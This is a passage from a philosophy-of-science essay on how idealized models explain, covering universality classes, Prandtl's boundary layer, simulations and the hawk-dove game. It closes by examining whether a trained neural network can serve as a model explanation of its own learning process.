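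Each of them seems right about the other's preferred method, so the demonstration is less complete, even in physics, than Batterman and Rice suggest. It is less complete still for the sex ratio. Povich (2018), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, points out that biologists would need a mathematical method other than renormalization, and that Batterman and Rice do not say what it might be.

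### Is it the model that explains?

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, made three objections to the account. The first is a version of the flagpole problem and concerns the direction of explanation. If the lattice gas explains how water flows because the two belong to the same universality class, then water should also explain how the lattice gas flows. But scientists do not explain a simple program's behaviour by citing a river's.

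McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining. Batterman and Rice want to explain why water, air, oil and the lattice gas all flow alike, and the explanation is the demonstration that the differences between them are irrelevant. The lattice gas and water are both instances of this pattern, so neither explains it. As McKenna puts it, "The model itself is not the explanans", so there is no point in asking why the model explains the water and not the reverse.

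This reading answers the objection, but it implies that minimal models explain nothing by themselves, and Batterman and Rice set out to say what makes them explanatory. Bokulich requires a model explanation to make essential reference to a model. If physicists could work out which fluids belong to the class without mentioning the lattice gas, then by her standard they would have explained the pattern without giving a model explanation of it.

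Lange also argues that the account is a common features account after all, because all systems in a universality class have in common that they reach the same fixed point. McKenna answers that mentioning a shared feature is not enough to make something a common features account. One must also claim that the model explains because it is accurate in that respect, and Batterman and Rice don't claim this about the fixed point. McKenna may be right, but other shared features cause Batterman and Rice more trouble. The lattice gas must also share locality, conservation and symmetry with real fluids. On a square grid, it loses the symmetry and stops flowing like a real fluid.

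Lange also objects that Batterman and Rice ask too much of an explanation. A physicist may explain some behaviour of a fluid by a symmetry without knowing why the symmetry holds. Lange does not think this further question makes the explanation incomplete. McKenna replies that without answers to the wider questions, the match between the lattice gas and water might be a coincidence, and nobody would be entitled to use the model to explain the water's behaviour.

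That is a good reason to want evidence that the omitted details do not matter, but not obviously a reason to want to know why they do not matter, or why so many fluids have the same three features. Povich makes this point with apples, tomatoes and bowling balls, which all roll down a slope because they are roughly round. Anyone can find out that colour is irrelevant to rolling without studying the physics of colour. There is probably no good answer to why apples and bowling balls are both round, yet their roundness still explains why they roll. Povich adds that if every feature cited in an explanation needed its own explanation, hardly anything would count as explained.

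He also argues that renormalization cannot answer the questions Batterman and Rice pose, because it establishes only that certain details are irrelevant, not why they are. For example, the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex but appears to be irrelevant to consciousness, and knowing this does not explain why. His criticism is slightly too strong, because renormalization does give the rate at which each difference shrinks, and Povich himself allows that the distinction is blurry in the case of the lattice gas. He is more convincing when he says that renormalization cannot explain why water has the symmetry and some other liquids lack it, since explaining that requires studying the particular liquids.

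### Explaining by what matters

Povich proposes that minimal models explain because they accurately represent the features on which the behaviour depends. He calls this the generalized ontic conception of explanation. It is "ontic" because what makes an explanation good is how things depend on one another in the world, and "generalized" because the dependence need not be causal. For instance, a fluid's symmetry depends on its molecules, but he thinks it would be odd to say that the parts cause a property of the whole. Renormalization is still important in his account as a way of discovering which features matter. Reutlinger (2016), in *Do Renormalization Group Explanations Conform to the Commonality Strategy?*, likewise argues that explanations using renormalization work by citing what different systems have in common.

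One advantage of this view is that it raises what-if questions that people can check. Some liquid crystals have rod-shaped molecules that tend to line up, so the liquid has a preferred direction and the ordinary Navier–Stokes equations do not describe it accurately. One would expect this sort of failure if fluid behaviour depends on symmetry. For the sex ratio, Povich imagines injecting all the males in a population, generation after generation, with something that speeds up their metabolism, so that sons take more resources to raise. The population should drift away from equal numbers and, by Fisher's formula, towards daughters.

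Batterman accepts that a good minimal model shares the most important features of its targets, but he asks why those features are the important ones. He quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who imagined a computer large enough to solve the basic quantum equations for a complicated system. Even if it gave the right exponent, Fisher said, we would still not understand why the exponent depends only on dimension and symmetry. Batterman argues that a theory of universality has to explain this dependence, so citing dimension and symmetry only begins the explanation.

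He is right that explaining each system separately would not explain the pattern. Franklin illustrates this with a traveller in a country where every family puts its youngest child to bed with the head lower than the feet. One family says this makes the child taller, another says cleverer, and a third says it keeps the head cool. Even if the traveller believes them all, she will still wonder why so many families do the same odd thing. Franklin concludes that to explain a shared behaviour, we must find a feature the systems have in common and show that it is enough to produce the behaviour.

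This seems the best way to settle the dispute, and it makes Batterman and Rice about half right. They were right that physicists need to show that the other details are irrelevant, at least when the question is why very different systems behave alike. They were wrong to deny that the shared features help explain this. The lattice gas would not flow like water without locality, conservation and symmetry, and showing that the other details are irrelevant also shows that these three features matter.

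### Universality as a reason to trust a model

Rice has since defended a more modest claim. In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, Rice (2020) holds that scientists are justified in using an idealized model to explain a real system's behaviour if the model and the system belong to the same universality class. Scientists can also justify a model in other ways, and a justified model may still explain nothing. His account of explanation itself relies on counterfactual dependence, as Woodward's and Bokulich's do. Universality has much the same role as Bokulich's justificatory step, but scientists do not have to correct the idealizations one by one or derive the model from a deeper theory of its target.

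His main example is a model of growth that Murray Eden published in 1961. It starts with one occupied site on a grid. At each step the computer fills a randomly chosen empty site next to an occupied one. After many steps this produces a cluster with a ragged edge. Eden admitted that the resemblance to any complicated organism was slight. The model's cells are all identical, never move and never die. Even so, researchers have used models of this kind for epidemics, forest fires and the growth of towns.

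The Eden model belongs to a universality class named after Kardar, Parisi and Zhang, who proposed an equation for growing surfaces in 1986. In this class, growth at each point depends only on what is nearby, deep hollows fill in quickly, the speed of growth depends on the slope of the edge, and the randomness at one place and time is unrelated to the randomness elsewhere or later. In such systems, roughness grows over time with an exponent of 1/3, so an edge that has been growing for eight times as long is twice as rough. Once the roughness has stopped increasing, it depends on the length of the edge with an exponent of 1/2, so an edge four times the length is twice as rough.

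In 2011 Juan Bonachela and colleagues compared these exponents with measurements of real bacterial colonies. Different strains gave similar values, which suggested that the details of the bacteria did not matter much, but one exponent did not reliably match the model's. The researchers then replaced the changing randomness in their model with "quenched" randomness, which stays fixed in place, as bumps in the ground would. This put the model in a different universality class, and its exponents matched those of the colonies. The model did not need irregularly shaped cells, long-range movement or substances released outside the cells to produce the same behaviour.

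Rice takes this as a case in which scientists justify a badly distorted model by universality rather than by showing that it represents the relevant causes correctly. Although nobody could learn how a bacterium divides from the Eden model, the researchers had to change its kind of randomness before it fitted, and that is a feature a model and a colony can share. So accuracy still matters here, but about a few general features rather than about cells.

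The argument may also be partly circular. The researchers placed the colonies in a universality class because their edges roughened at the right rates, and those rates were what the model was supposed to explain. The method can rule models out, since the first one failed. The second is harder to assess, because the researchers looked for a model that would fit and then found one. They could get better evidence by growing bacteria in conditions that differ only in the kind of randomness and checking whether the exponents change as the two models predict. Simple models of how neural networks learn need a similar check before researchers use them to explain networks that differ from them in most details.

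## Boundary layers and sparrow plumage

Batterman and Rice wanted a demonstration that a model's omissions make no difference. Margaret Morrison and Angela Potochnik put less weight on such demonstrations and more on what scientists do with a model. One of Morrison's main cases is a 1904 model of fluid flow, and one of Potochnik's is a model of birds competing for food.

### Prandtl's boundary layer

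Water and air have very little viscosity, or internal friction. If mathematicians ignore it, they can solve the equations of flow for some shapes. But Jean d'Alembert observed in 1768 that a body moving steadily through a fluid without viscosity would meet no resistance, and real bodies do. Including viscosity gives the Navier–Stokes equations, which have no general solution. Heidelberger, in *Models in Fluid Dynamics*, repeats the chemist Cyril Hinshelwood's complaint that the field consisted of engineers who observed things nobody could explain and mathematicians who explained things nobody could observe.

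The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl found a way out by dividing the fluid in two. Fluid that touches a solid surface sticks to it, so its speed there is zero, while a little further out it moves as fast as the rest of the stream. Prandtl confined friction to the thin layer in between, the boundary layer, and treated everything outside it as frictionless. For smooth flow along a flat plate, the thickness of the layer is roughly

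δ ≈ 5 √(ν*x*/*U*)

where *x* is the distance from the front edge, *U* is the speed of the stream and ν is the viscosity divided by the density. In water flowing at one metre per second, the layer is about 1.6 millimetres thick ten centimetres along the plate.

Friction is proportional to the viscosity multiplied by how steeply the speed changes with depth. The speed changes so steeply across the layer that friction matters even in water. We can also use the model to work out what would happen in a different fluid. With a quarter of the viscosity and the same density, the layer would be half as thick and the change in speed twice as steep, so friction would fall by half rather than by three quarters.

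On a round body such as a ball, the layer has a larger effect. A frictionless fluid would close up smoothly behind the ball and push it forwards as hard as the fluid in front pushes it back. In a real fluid, friction slows the layer so much that it separates from the surface and leaves a swirling wake, where the fluid pushes forwards less strongly. Prandtl tested this idea on a cylinder in flowing water, using mica flakes to make the motion visible. He cut a slit in the cylinder where the flow separated. When he removed the boundary layer by drawing water into the cylinder through the slit, the flow stayed attached. This is the kind of intervention Woodward has in mind, and it was not possible with Bohr's orbits.

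The division into two parts is still an idealization. The fluid outside the layer has the same viscosity as the fluid inside it, and the layer has no sharp edge.

### Morrison on models and theories

In *Models as autonomous agents*, Morrison (1999) asked how models that scientists know to be false can provide information about the world. Part of her answer is that models are partly independent of both theory and data, so scientists can use them to investigate either. Prandtl began with a physical idea about where friction matters and used it to decide how to simplify the Navier–Stokes equations. His boundary layer model was therefore neither derived from those equations nor a summary of measurements. Mathematicians did not develop a powerful general technique for deriving solutions of this kind from the full equations until the early 1950s, so much of what Bokulich would call the justificatory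 step from above came decades after engineers had started using the model.

Heidelberger makes the stronger claim that the boundary layer model is informative about the world, whereas the Navier–Stokes equations are too abstract to give definite information about any particular flow. This seems to go too far. The equations do have definite consequences, which engineers in 1904 had no way to work out but computers can now calculate approximately for many flows. Still, Prandtl's model makes it obvious that a ball's drag originates in a thin layer on its surface, and a long table of computed speeds would not.

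Morrison wrote that models explain because "in representing these systems, they exhibit certain kinds of structural dependencies". Bokulich calls this remark suggestive but unelaborated. Morrison may have meant dependencies like those in Prandtl's model, which shows how drag depends on the boundary layer and how the layer depends on viscosity, speed and distance. But the remark doesn't clearly exclude models that explain nothing. Balmer's formula, for example, shows how the wavelengths of hydrogen's lines depend on whole numbers, but it doesn't explain those wavelengths.

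Morrison offers no general test, because she doubts that a general theory of models is possible. But she does judge particular models, and Claus Beisbart (2015) describes her judgments in a review of her book *Reconstructing Reality*. Physicists use about 30 models of the atomic nucleus that contradict one another about its basic structure, and she thinks that anyone who calls each of them true from its own perspective ends up treating them as mere instruments. She is more favourable to models of turbulence, which share their fundamental assumptions and suit different applications. She also defends the model of superconductivity in which electrons form pairs, because earlier work gave physicists good reasons for the pairing and they did not introduce it just to get the right answer.

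Prandtl's model does well by these standards. Hermann von Helmholtz had earlier explained why a flow separates from a surface by wrongly assuming that the pressure falls to zero where moving and still fluid meet. Prandtl did not need this assumption. However, a formula fitted to drag measurements could agree with everything physicists know and still not explain the drag. Morrison can therefore explain why a particular model fails, but she has no rule for judging a new one. Beisbart also complains that she describes how scientists gain understanding from false assumptions without saying why this is possible, and the complaint seems fair.

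### When a simulation counts as evidence

In *Reconstructing Reality* (2015), Morrison also argues that some computer simulations can provide evidence as good as an experiment's. She points out that measurement itself relies on models. To measure gravity with a pendulum, for example, a physicist times the swings and then calculates the result using a model of the pendulum that corrects for friction and air. Someone who simulates a cluster of galaxies also studies a model in place of the cluster itself. Morrison concludes that the output of some simulations counts as measurement.

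For this, she requires programmers to verify the simulation by showing that the computer solves the model's equations correctly. They must also validate it by comparing its results with data, preferably from experiments designed to test particular parts of the simulation. Even then, she accepts that only a material experiment can establish that something new exists.

Humphreys (2016), in *Models, Mathematics, and Measurement*, uses a die to show the limits of simulation. To simulate rolling it, a programmer has to enter the probability of each face, so no number of simulated rolls could reveal that a real die is loaded. Engineers likewise need a real sample to find out how stiff a particular stainless steel is. But physicists can get critical exponents, such as β in the previous section, from simulations, because many different materials share the same exponents.

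Validating a simulation is harder when the experiment also depends on simulations. The physicists who discovered the Higgs particle used simulations both to design their detectors and to analyse the data, so a match between data and simulation could have been partly circular. Morrison answers that test runs of the apparatus supplied data that did not depend on the final search. Beisbart thinks she has shown only that it is sometimes reasonable to trust a simulation as much as an experiment, not that simulating is a way of experimenting. The weaker claim is more plausible, but that trust still requires checking the simulation against something outside it.

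### Dark and pale sparrows

Harris's sparrows in the same flock range from pale to dark. The dark birds almost always drive the pale ones away from food, yet colour is unrelated to strength, survival or breeding success. In *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*, Potochnik discusses how the biologist John Maynard Smith used a model called the hawk–dove game to explain this mixture.

In the simplest version, two birds meet over food worth 2 units of fitness (roughly, expected offspring). A "hawk" fights for the food and a "dove" gives way to a hawk. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the 2 units or suffering an injury that lowers its fitness by 10, so each averages (2 − 10)/2 = −4. Two doves get 1 unit each.

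| | Meeting a hawk | Meeting a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's average gain | −4 | 2 |
| Dove's average gain | 0 | 1 |

If a fraction *p* of the birds are hawks, a hawk averages −4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − 6*p* and a dove averages 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* is one fifth. If only a tenth of the birds are hawks, hawks average 1.4 and doves 0.9, so hawks become more common. If half are hawks, they average −1 and doves 0.5, so hawks become rarer. The stable fraction is the value of the food divided by the loss from an injury, provided that the loss is greater than the value. The numbers here are illustrative, so there is no reason to expect exactly one sparrow in five to be dark.

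A real sparrow's colour is a badge of status, so a pale sparrow can see a dark one coming and leave, whereas a bird in the game does not know in advance whether its opponent will fight. The badge also makes cheating possible. When one fifth of the birds in the game are hawks, every bird averages 0.8. An impostor that looked dark but fled from the real hawks would average 1.6, because it would take the food in four meetings out of five and never fight. If the hawks always forced it to fight, and it did as badly as they do against each other, its average would fall back to 0.8. The simplest game does not include impostors, so it cannot explain why the badge remains reliable.

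Rohwer and Rice (2016) argue in *How Are Models and Explanations Related?* that a model that is not itself an explanation can still give scientists understanding that helps them find one. The simplest game may do this for the sparrows. It shows how fighters and yielders could coexist, but biologists still have to find out whether that is why they coexist in these birds.

### Idealizations and causal patterns

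In Potochnik's view, explanations show causal patterns. A causal pattern includes what a phenomenon depends on and the range of circumstances in which that dependence holds, which she calls the pattern's scope. Suppose a cup of coffee has cooled to 70 degrees Fahrenheit. We could explain this by tracing how evaporation, conduction and radiation cooled it from 170 degrees over four hours, or by saying that the office is at 70 degrees and the coffee has been there for hours. Potochnik thinks the shorter explanation is at least sometimes better, because it also applies to yesterday's cold tea, which warmed to the same temperature.

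This gives idealizations a positive purpose. Like the crow model, the hawk–dove game assumes an infinite, asexual population. It also assumes that strategies spread in proportion to their success. Strevens would say that such falsehoods indicate what makes no difference. Potochnik allows the neglected factors to be important causes, as long as leaving them out makes the pattern of interest easier to see. Danne (2018), in *Idealizations in Science and Interventionist Causation*, mentions Potochnik's example of a railway map that shows San Francisco's stations evenly spaced along a straight line. The false spacing makes the map easier for passengers to use.

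Potochnik concludes that science aims at understanding rather than truth. A review of her 2017 book *Idealization and the Aims of Science* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* finds this hard to reconcile with her requirement that the causal patterns be real, since grasping a real pattern looks very much like knowing a truth about it. Currie, in *Big Dragons on Small Islands*, suggests that general claims in science can be true of the pattern even when they are only roughly true of any one animal or island. Potochnik herself speaks of "truths of causal patterns", which she takes to be partial truths about phenomena. She therefore gives up less than her conclusion suggests, because she still requires explanations to be true about the dependence they are meant to show, even if they are false about many details.

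### How the asker affects the answer

Potochnik also holds that what explains something depends partly on who wants to know. Suppose that the same genes can produce either a dark or a pale sparrow. A developmental biologist might explain a flock's mix of shades by how the genes respond to the surroundings, such as the number of aggressive birds in the flock. Someone who studies natural selection would cite the hawk–dove game. Both researchers are explaining why the flock has several shades instead of one, but neither answer would help the other researcher.

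Many philosophers accept this about conversation but deny that it affects what really explains the event. David Lewis thought that the whole explanation of an event is the whole truth about its causes, and that people pass on whatever part suits their listeners. Carl Craver told Potochnik that such questions belong in "the dustbin of pragmatics". Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, replies with the example of vampire bats, which share blood with companions that have failed to feed. One explanation is that a bat that gives blood will receive it when it goes hungry. Another describes how the habit passes from parents to offspring. She argues that combining the two would mislead someone who asked only about the benefits of sharing, because it would imply that those benefits depend on the details of inheritance.

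This seems too strong, because a listener could follow both halves of the combined explanation and find one of them irrelevant. But her argument does show that the facts alone do not determine which explanation to give, so anyone judging an explanation has to know the question. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) develops a formal theory of causal explanation that also starts from conversation.

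### Can a satisfying falsehood pass?

If explanations answer to the interests of an audience, an audience might be content with a false one. Potochnik's main safeguard is that interests only select among real causes. She adds a test of adequacy. If *E* is the event, *X* is the explanation and *K* is any other set of facts from the event's causal history, then

Pr(*E* | *X*) ≈ Pr(*E* | *X* and *K*)

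Learning more about the causes of an event should not greatly change how probable the explanation makes the event. Suppose someone flips a kitchen light switch, finds that the breaker has tripped and resets it, and the light comes on. Flipping the switch normally makes light very likely, but adding that the breaker had tripped makes it very unlikely. The switch alone therefore does not adequately explain the light, and the explanation has to include the reset breaker too. For the same reason, a gene that slightly raises the chance of taking up smoking does not by itself explain why a particular teenager started.

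An explanation can allow for a major cause without describing it. The sparrow game, for example, replaces all the genetics with the assumption that successful strategies spread. *Idealization and the Aims of Science* says an idealization is acceptable only if its departure from the truth is insignificant for the purpose at hand. Assuming an infinite population may be acceptable in a model of natural selection but not in a model of random changes in a small population. A simplified explanation of a neural network would have to meet the same standard to be defended as a useful idealization.

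These requirements exclude many false stories, but Potochnik sometimes seems too willing to treat a disagreement as a difference of interests. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused biologists of assuming that nearly every trait is an adaptation, when some are side effects of other traits. Potochnik suggests that the two sides were seeking different kinds of understanding. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* objects that a trait either is an adaptation or is not. If the sparrows' dark feathers were a side effect, the hawk–dove explanation of them would be wrong, even if it suited people who study selection.

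Currie's example of the Komodo dragon separates the two kinds of case. The dragon, a lizard weighing up to 70 kilograms, lives on a few small Indonesian islands. One model relates the size of the largest animal in a place to the land area, the animal's diet and whether it is warm-blooded. According to this model, the island of Flores could support a warm-blooded top predator of only about 5 kilograms, but a cold-blooded one could be much bigger because it needs less food. The model is compatible with two histories. The dragons' ancestors may have grown large on the islands, or they may already have been giants when they came from Australia. These histories contradict each other, so they can't both be true, whatever the audience.

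Potochnik's definition can therefore exclude false accounts that people find satisfying, because a false cause never counts as an explanation. It is less useful for detecting such accounts, because people must already know the main causes to apply the test of adequacy, and their satisfaction is no evidence that they do.

### What the four accounts demand

The four accounts set different requirements for explaining the sparrows' plumage with the hawk–dove game. Bokulich would want correct answers to what-if questions, such as whether dark birds become more common when injuries are less serious, and an argument about how far to trust the model. Batterman and Rice would want a demonstration that the details of genetics and flock size make no difference. Morrison would look for the structure of dependence in the game and judge it against what biologists know about sparrows, without assuming that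 the same standards suit other models. Potochnik would ask whether the game shows a real causal pattern that is useful to the person asking, and whether it allows for the major causes it leaves out.

The accounts disagree most sharply about what a model may omit. Batterman and Rice require the missing details to be irrelevant, whereas Potochnik lets a model neglect an important cause if some assumption stands in for it. Bokulich's question about injuries is probably the easiest to investigate, since biologists could compare flocks that differ in how risky fighting is. A correct prediction would support the game on all four accounts, though it would not by itself satisfy Batterman and Rice.

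## The trained model as an explanation of its own network

Biologists can compare the hawk–dove game with sparrows because the game and the birds are separate things. If a trained model's target is the network that produced it, it is less clear what anyone could compare the model with.

### Grimsley's argument

Grimsley makes his proposal in a single paragraph near the end of his paper, after he has rejected causal explanations of neural networks. He calls model explanations "an exciting possibility", and his reasoning has three steps:

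1. Training a deep neural network produces a model, which then makes the decisions.
2. Models can explain, as Bokulich, Batterman and Rice, Morrison and Potochnik have argued in different ways.
3. The trained model might therefore explain the network.

He then raises a dilemma:

4. If the trained model has to explain itself, the case is unlike those in the philosophical literature, where the model and the thing it explains are different.
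5. If the trained model explains only the learning network, nothing yet explains the trained model, which makes the decisions people care about.

Grimsley doesn't think this rules the idea out. He still lists model explanations among the approaches with potential, though he says they need more work.

Steps 1 and 2 use the word "model" differently. The models that philosophers discuss represent something, as Prandtl's model represents the flow around a ball, whereas an engineer's model is simply a trained network. One of Grimsley's examples is a network that tells strawberries from bananas. If it represents anything, it represents the difference between the fruits. It may have come from a certain architecture and training procedure, but a thing does not necessarily represent what produced it. Step 3 therefore needs a further reason to think that the trained model represents the learning network,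 and Grimsley does not give one.

### A model identical to its target

One proposal is that the trained model explains itself. It does extremely well on two of Bokulich's three conditions. Running the model is certain to give the right answer about how the output would change if one dot in a photograph were brighter. Nobody needs an argument about how far to trust the model as a guide to its target, because the two are the same thing. But this amounts to saying that the model behaves as it does because it behaves as it does. The proposal fails Bokulich's remaining condition, that an explanation must refer to a scientific model, because she takes every such model to idealize, abstract from or fictionalize its target. She has suggested that a complete and accurate description of a system may not be a model at all.

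In 1945, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener similarly thought that no substantial part of the universe was simple enough to grasp without abstraction, which meant replacing it with a model of similar but simpler structure. Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, also quotes their conclusion that partial models are the only means science has developed for understanding the universe. But their best-known remark, which the website Today in Science History reproduces, seems to recommend the opposite: "The best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat."

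The remark is true if "best" means most accurate. Whatever a vet learns by examining a cat certainly applies to that cat. But the cat is no simpler than itself, so using it as a model makes nothing easier to understand. *Advancing One Health Toxicology Through the Common Carp (Cyprinus carpio) Model* makes this point about animal experiments, and compares a model that includes every variable to the useless life-size maps in stories by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges. It adds that even the same cat is a perfect model only at the same moment, because animals change. A trained model's weights, by contrast, stay fixed, so a copy of the file is as good as the original.

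Engineers can delete units from such a copy to see what happens, without disturbing the version that handles loan applications. If they discover that one group of units responds to the applicant's postcode, they have begun to explain the loan refusals, but the explanation is that finding and not the copy they experimented on.

Social scientists had the same difficulty with early computer simulations. Starbuck (2004), in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*, recalls a fellow doctoral student, Charles Bonini, who simulated an imaginary firm's pricing and production decisions. Bonini could quickly generate many years of decisions and vary how the firm made them, but he wrote in 1963 that "we cannot pinpoint the explicit causal mechanism in the model". Starbuck named the general problem Bonini's paradox: as a model becomes more realistic, it becomes as hard to understand as the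 process it represents.

Starbuck adds that programmers can make a simulation record every step of its calculations, but there are usually so many steps that the record is hard to interpret. A full list of a network's activations has the same drawback. He also cites studies which found that, to understand a computer program, people need to reason both from its assumptions to their consequences and from its behaviour back to the assumptions responsible for it. Running a trained model shows the consequences of its weights, but nobody can easily reason back from an output to the weights responsible for it.

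A case from geology shows what a simpler model can add. A braided river has many channels that split, rejoin and shift over time. In 1994 Brad Murray and Chris Paola modelled one as a grid of cells, with simple rules for moving water and sediment from each cell to the next. Their channels braided under any rules that made the amount of sediment rise more steeply than the flow of water. Murray and Paola concluded that, to braid, a river needs only a bed of loose sediment that the water can move and enough room for the water to spread sideways.

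Other geologists try to include as much detail as their computers can handle. They solve the Navier–Stokes equations in three dimensions and may add the effects of wind and waves. According to Bokulich, these simulations are the best tools for predicting what a braided river will do, but they give very little insight into why rivers braid. She calls this a division of cognitive labour, in which some models are better for explaining and others for predicting. A trained model, taken as a model of itself, is an extreme case of the second kind, because it leaves nothing out and predicts its own outputs perfectly.

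A more sensible reading of the idea that a trained model explains itself is that its weights might explain its outputs. If a bank's network refuses a loan, the weights and the details of the application together entail the refusal, much as Hempel's laws and facts entail the movement of the mercury. Because the weights are distinct from the refusal, this explanation is not circular, and Grimsley's worry about a model explaining itself does not apply. However, nobody can follow the derivation. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, remark that researchers asked how such a network tells a cat from a dog can only point to its weights and arithmetic. This difficulty comes from the network's size and disappears if the network is small enough.

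### A network with one weight

The smallest possible network has one weight *w* and multiplies its input by it:

*f*(*x*) = *wx*

Suppose that there is one training example, in which the input is 1 and the right answer is 2. Let the loss be half the square of the gap between the output and the right answer, ½(*w* − 2)². The slope of this loss is *w* − 2, so with a step size of 0.5 the rule for gradient descent is

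new *w* = *w* − 0.5(*w* − 2)

Each step halves the distance between *w* and 2. If *w* starts at 0, it becomes 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and after ten steps it is about 1.998.

The training example and the rule explain why the weight ends up close to 2. We can also use them to work out what would have happened under other conditions. If the right answer had been 3, the weight would have approached 3. If the weight had started at 5, it would have moved to 3.5, then 2.75, and still approached 2. A step size of 0.25 would have made training slower without changing the result. With a step size of 3, the weight would have gone from 0 to 6, −6 and 18, and would never have settled.

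The architecture is also part of the explanation. If the engineer had added a constant, so that *f*(*x*) = *wx* + *c*, and started both *w* and *c* at 0, a single step of size 0.5 would have raised each to 1. The resulting network would fit the training example perfectly, but it would give 3 for an input of 2, whereas the original gives about 4.

The final weight does not explain any of these things. If someone replaced it with 7, the right answer in the training example would still be 2, and the rule would still halve the gap at every step. As with the flagpole and its shadow, the dependence runs one way. The final weight also does not show how it was produced. Training on an input of 0.5 with a right answer of 1 would also lead to 2, and an engineer could have typed in a 2. A network with a different structure can also learn the same function. If the input passes through two weights in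 a row, so that *f*(*x*) = *abx*, and both start at 1 with a step size of 0.1, each approaches 1.414, and their product approaches 2.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) describes an architecture as defining a set of networks that differ only in their weights and similar values. In the one-weight case, the set contains every straight line through the origin, and training finds the line with a slope of 2. That line cannot explain why the engineer considered only lines through the origin, or how training works.

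Explanations of larger networks also use facts about training to explain the trained model. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, discusses facial recognition systems that were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Researchers traced the difference to the training data, which consisted mainly of light-skinned faces, and more representative data greatly reduced it. Lillicrap and Kording argue more generally for explaining networks this way. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects, and students understand those lines far better than anyone understands the resulting weights. Someone who had the trained network but didn't know how it had learned could do little with it except the one task it already performs.

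Most of the information in a network's weights comes from the training data, and as Lillicrap and Kording concede, nobody can take in the contents of a huge collection of photographs. So "gradient descent on these photographs" may explain why a network is worse at recognizing some faces than others, but not how it recognizes any of them.

Grimsley complains about this half of the dilemma that an explanation of the learning network would leave the trained model unexplained. This would disappoint someone whose loan the network had refused, but it would not prevent the trained model from explaining the learning network, because explanations usually rely on something they leave unexplained. Fisher's model, for example, explains the sex ratio without explaining why animals have two sexes. Grimsley seems to concede too much, however, when he allows that the trained model may explain the learning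 network, since the one-weight example suggests that it doesn't.

### Explaining and being evidence

People can still learn a lot about training from a trained model. A fossil fish in a mainland quarry is good evidence that the area was once under water, although the fish does not explain why the water was there. Similarly, the poor results for darker faces were evidence of a gap in the training data, but they did not explain why the people who collected the data had left those faces out.

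A small field of research treats weights as evidence of this kind. According to *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026), the weights of a trained network reflect its architecture, the course of its training and the task it learned. *Hyper-Representations* (2024) lists three ways to study a network: testing its behaviour, investigating the factors that produced it, and analysing its weights as the outcome of training. For example, the distribution of the weights can help researchers tell whether a network has fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

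Sometimes the evidence is good enough to recover the training data. Buijsman notes that people can often do this without full access to the system. In the one-weight case, someone who knows that the weight began at 0, that the input was 1 and that one step of size 0.5 took the weight to 1 can easily calculate that the right answer was 2. The calculation is valid, but the weight's move to 1 does not explain why the right answer was 2.

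If the mathematics works in both directions, something else must determine the direction of explanation. Some philosophers have suggested that only one direction gives definite answers, since many different changes to an input could produce the same change in the output. Buijsman replies that programs already exist that find the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, so the reverse direction can give definite answers too. He proposes that the direction be set by the order in which a computer carries out the steps. The data must exist before training starts, and training must finish before the network handles new inputs. Changing an earlier step can affect later ones, but changing the final output does not affect the input or the training data.

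This works well for explaining a trained model or one of its outputs. Buijsman admits that it does not cover general mathematical results about learning, which have no steps to carry out in order. But the order does settle Grimsley's proposal, since the trained weights come at the end of training.

The trained model may be a model of the learning network in some sense, but it doesn't follow that it explains the network. In 1965, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky proposed that one object is a model of another to the extent that an observer can use it to answer questions about the other. Podnieks thinks this definition deserves more attention, and by its standard trained weights are a model of the training that produced them. By the same standard, a fossil fish is a model of an ancient sea, although it doesn't explain the sea. The definition may still be a good one for many purposes.

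### A simplified description, or one model for many

The best defence of the proposal gives up the idea that the model and its target are identical, since someone might instead explain a trained model by a simplified description of it. After ten steps of training, the one-weight network multiplies its input by about 1.998, which can be simplified to doubling. This description is slightly false, since the output for 3 is 5.994, but it is the sort of harmless idealization that Elgin and Sober accept. It explains why the outputs for 3 and 4 are close to 6 and 8, and it leaves out the weight's small difference from 2, which is an accident of when training stopped.

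Rosenblueth and Wiener would have called the description a formal model. According to *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*, they defined a formal model as an assertion, in logical terms, of an idealized and relatively simple situation with the same structure as the original. Such a description differs from the trained model, so Grimsley's worry about a model explaining itself no longer arises.

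Nobody knows how often large networks have such descriptions. Their weights are certainly somewhat redundant. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) reports that one training method produces networks that work as well as the usual kind with a fraction of the weights, and that researchers in another study could predict up to 95% of the weights from the rest. But a smaller network may be just as opaque. Lillicrap and Kording wrote in 2019 that networks trained on a standard set of photographs could not easily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and that even the compressed networks could not be understood.

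They compare two games. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows just three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. They suspect that networks which recognize objects are more like Go, because such networks store facts about a complicated world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often carry them, and no short principle would imply both facts.

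This is a good argument against a short description of everything a network does, but a weaker one against a short description of one ability. Murray and Paola's model explained why rivers braid, though they did not try to predict the position of every channel in a real river. If researchers find a simple description of how a network performs one task, that description is the explanation. It is also a second model, so someone has to check both its fidelity and whether the network works as described.

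Another defence relies on the other half of the remark about the cat, that a good model of a cat is another cat. Engineers could train the same learning network a hundred times from different random weights and study one of the trained models closely. That model would represent the other ninety-nine, much as a laboratory animal represents its species. Suppose they found that it separates cats from dogs by the shape of the ears, and that all the others do so too. They would have discovered an interesting fact about the learning network by studying a trained model.

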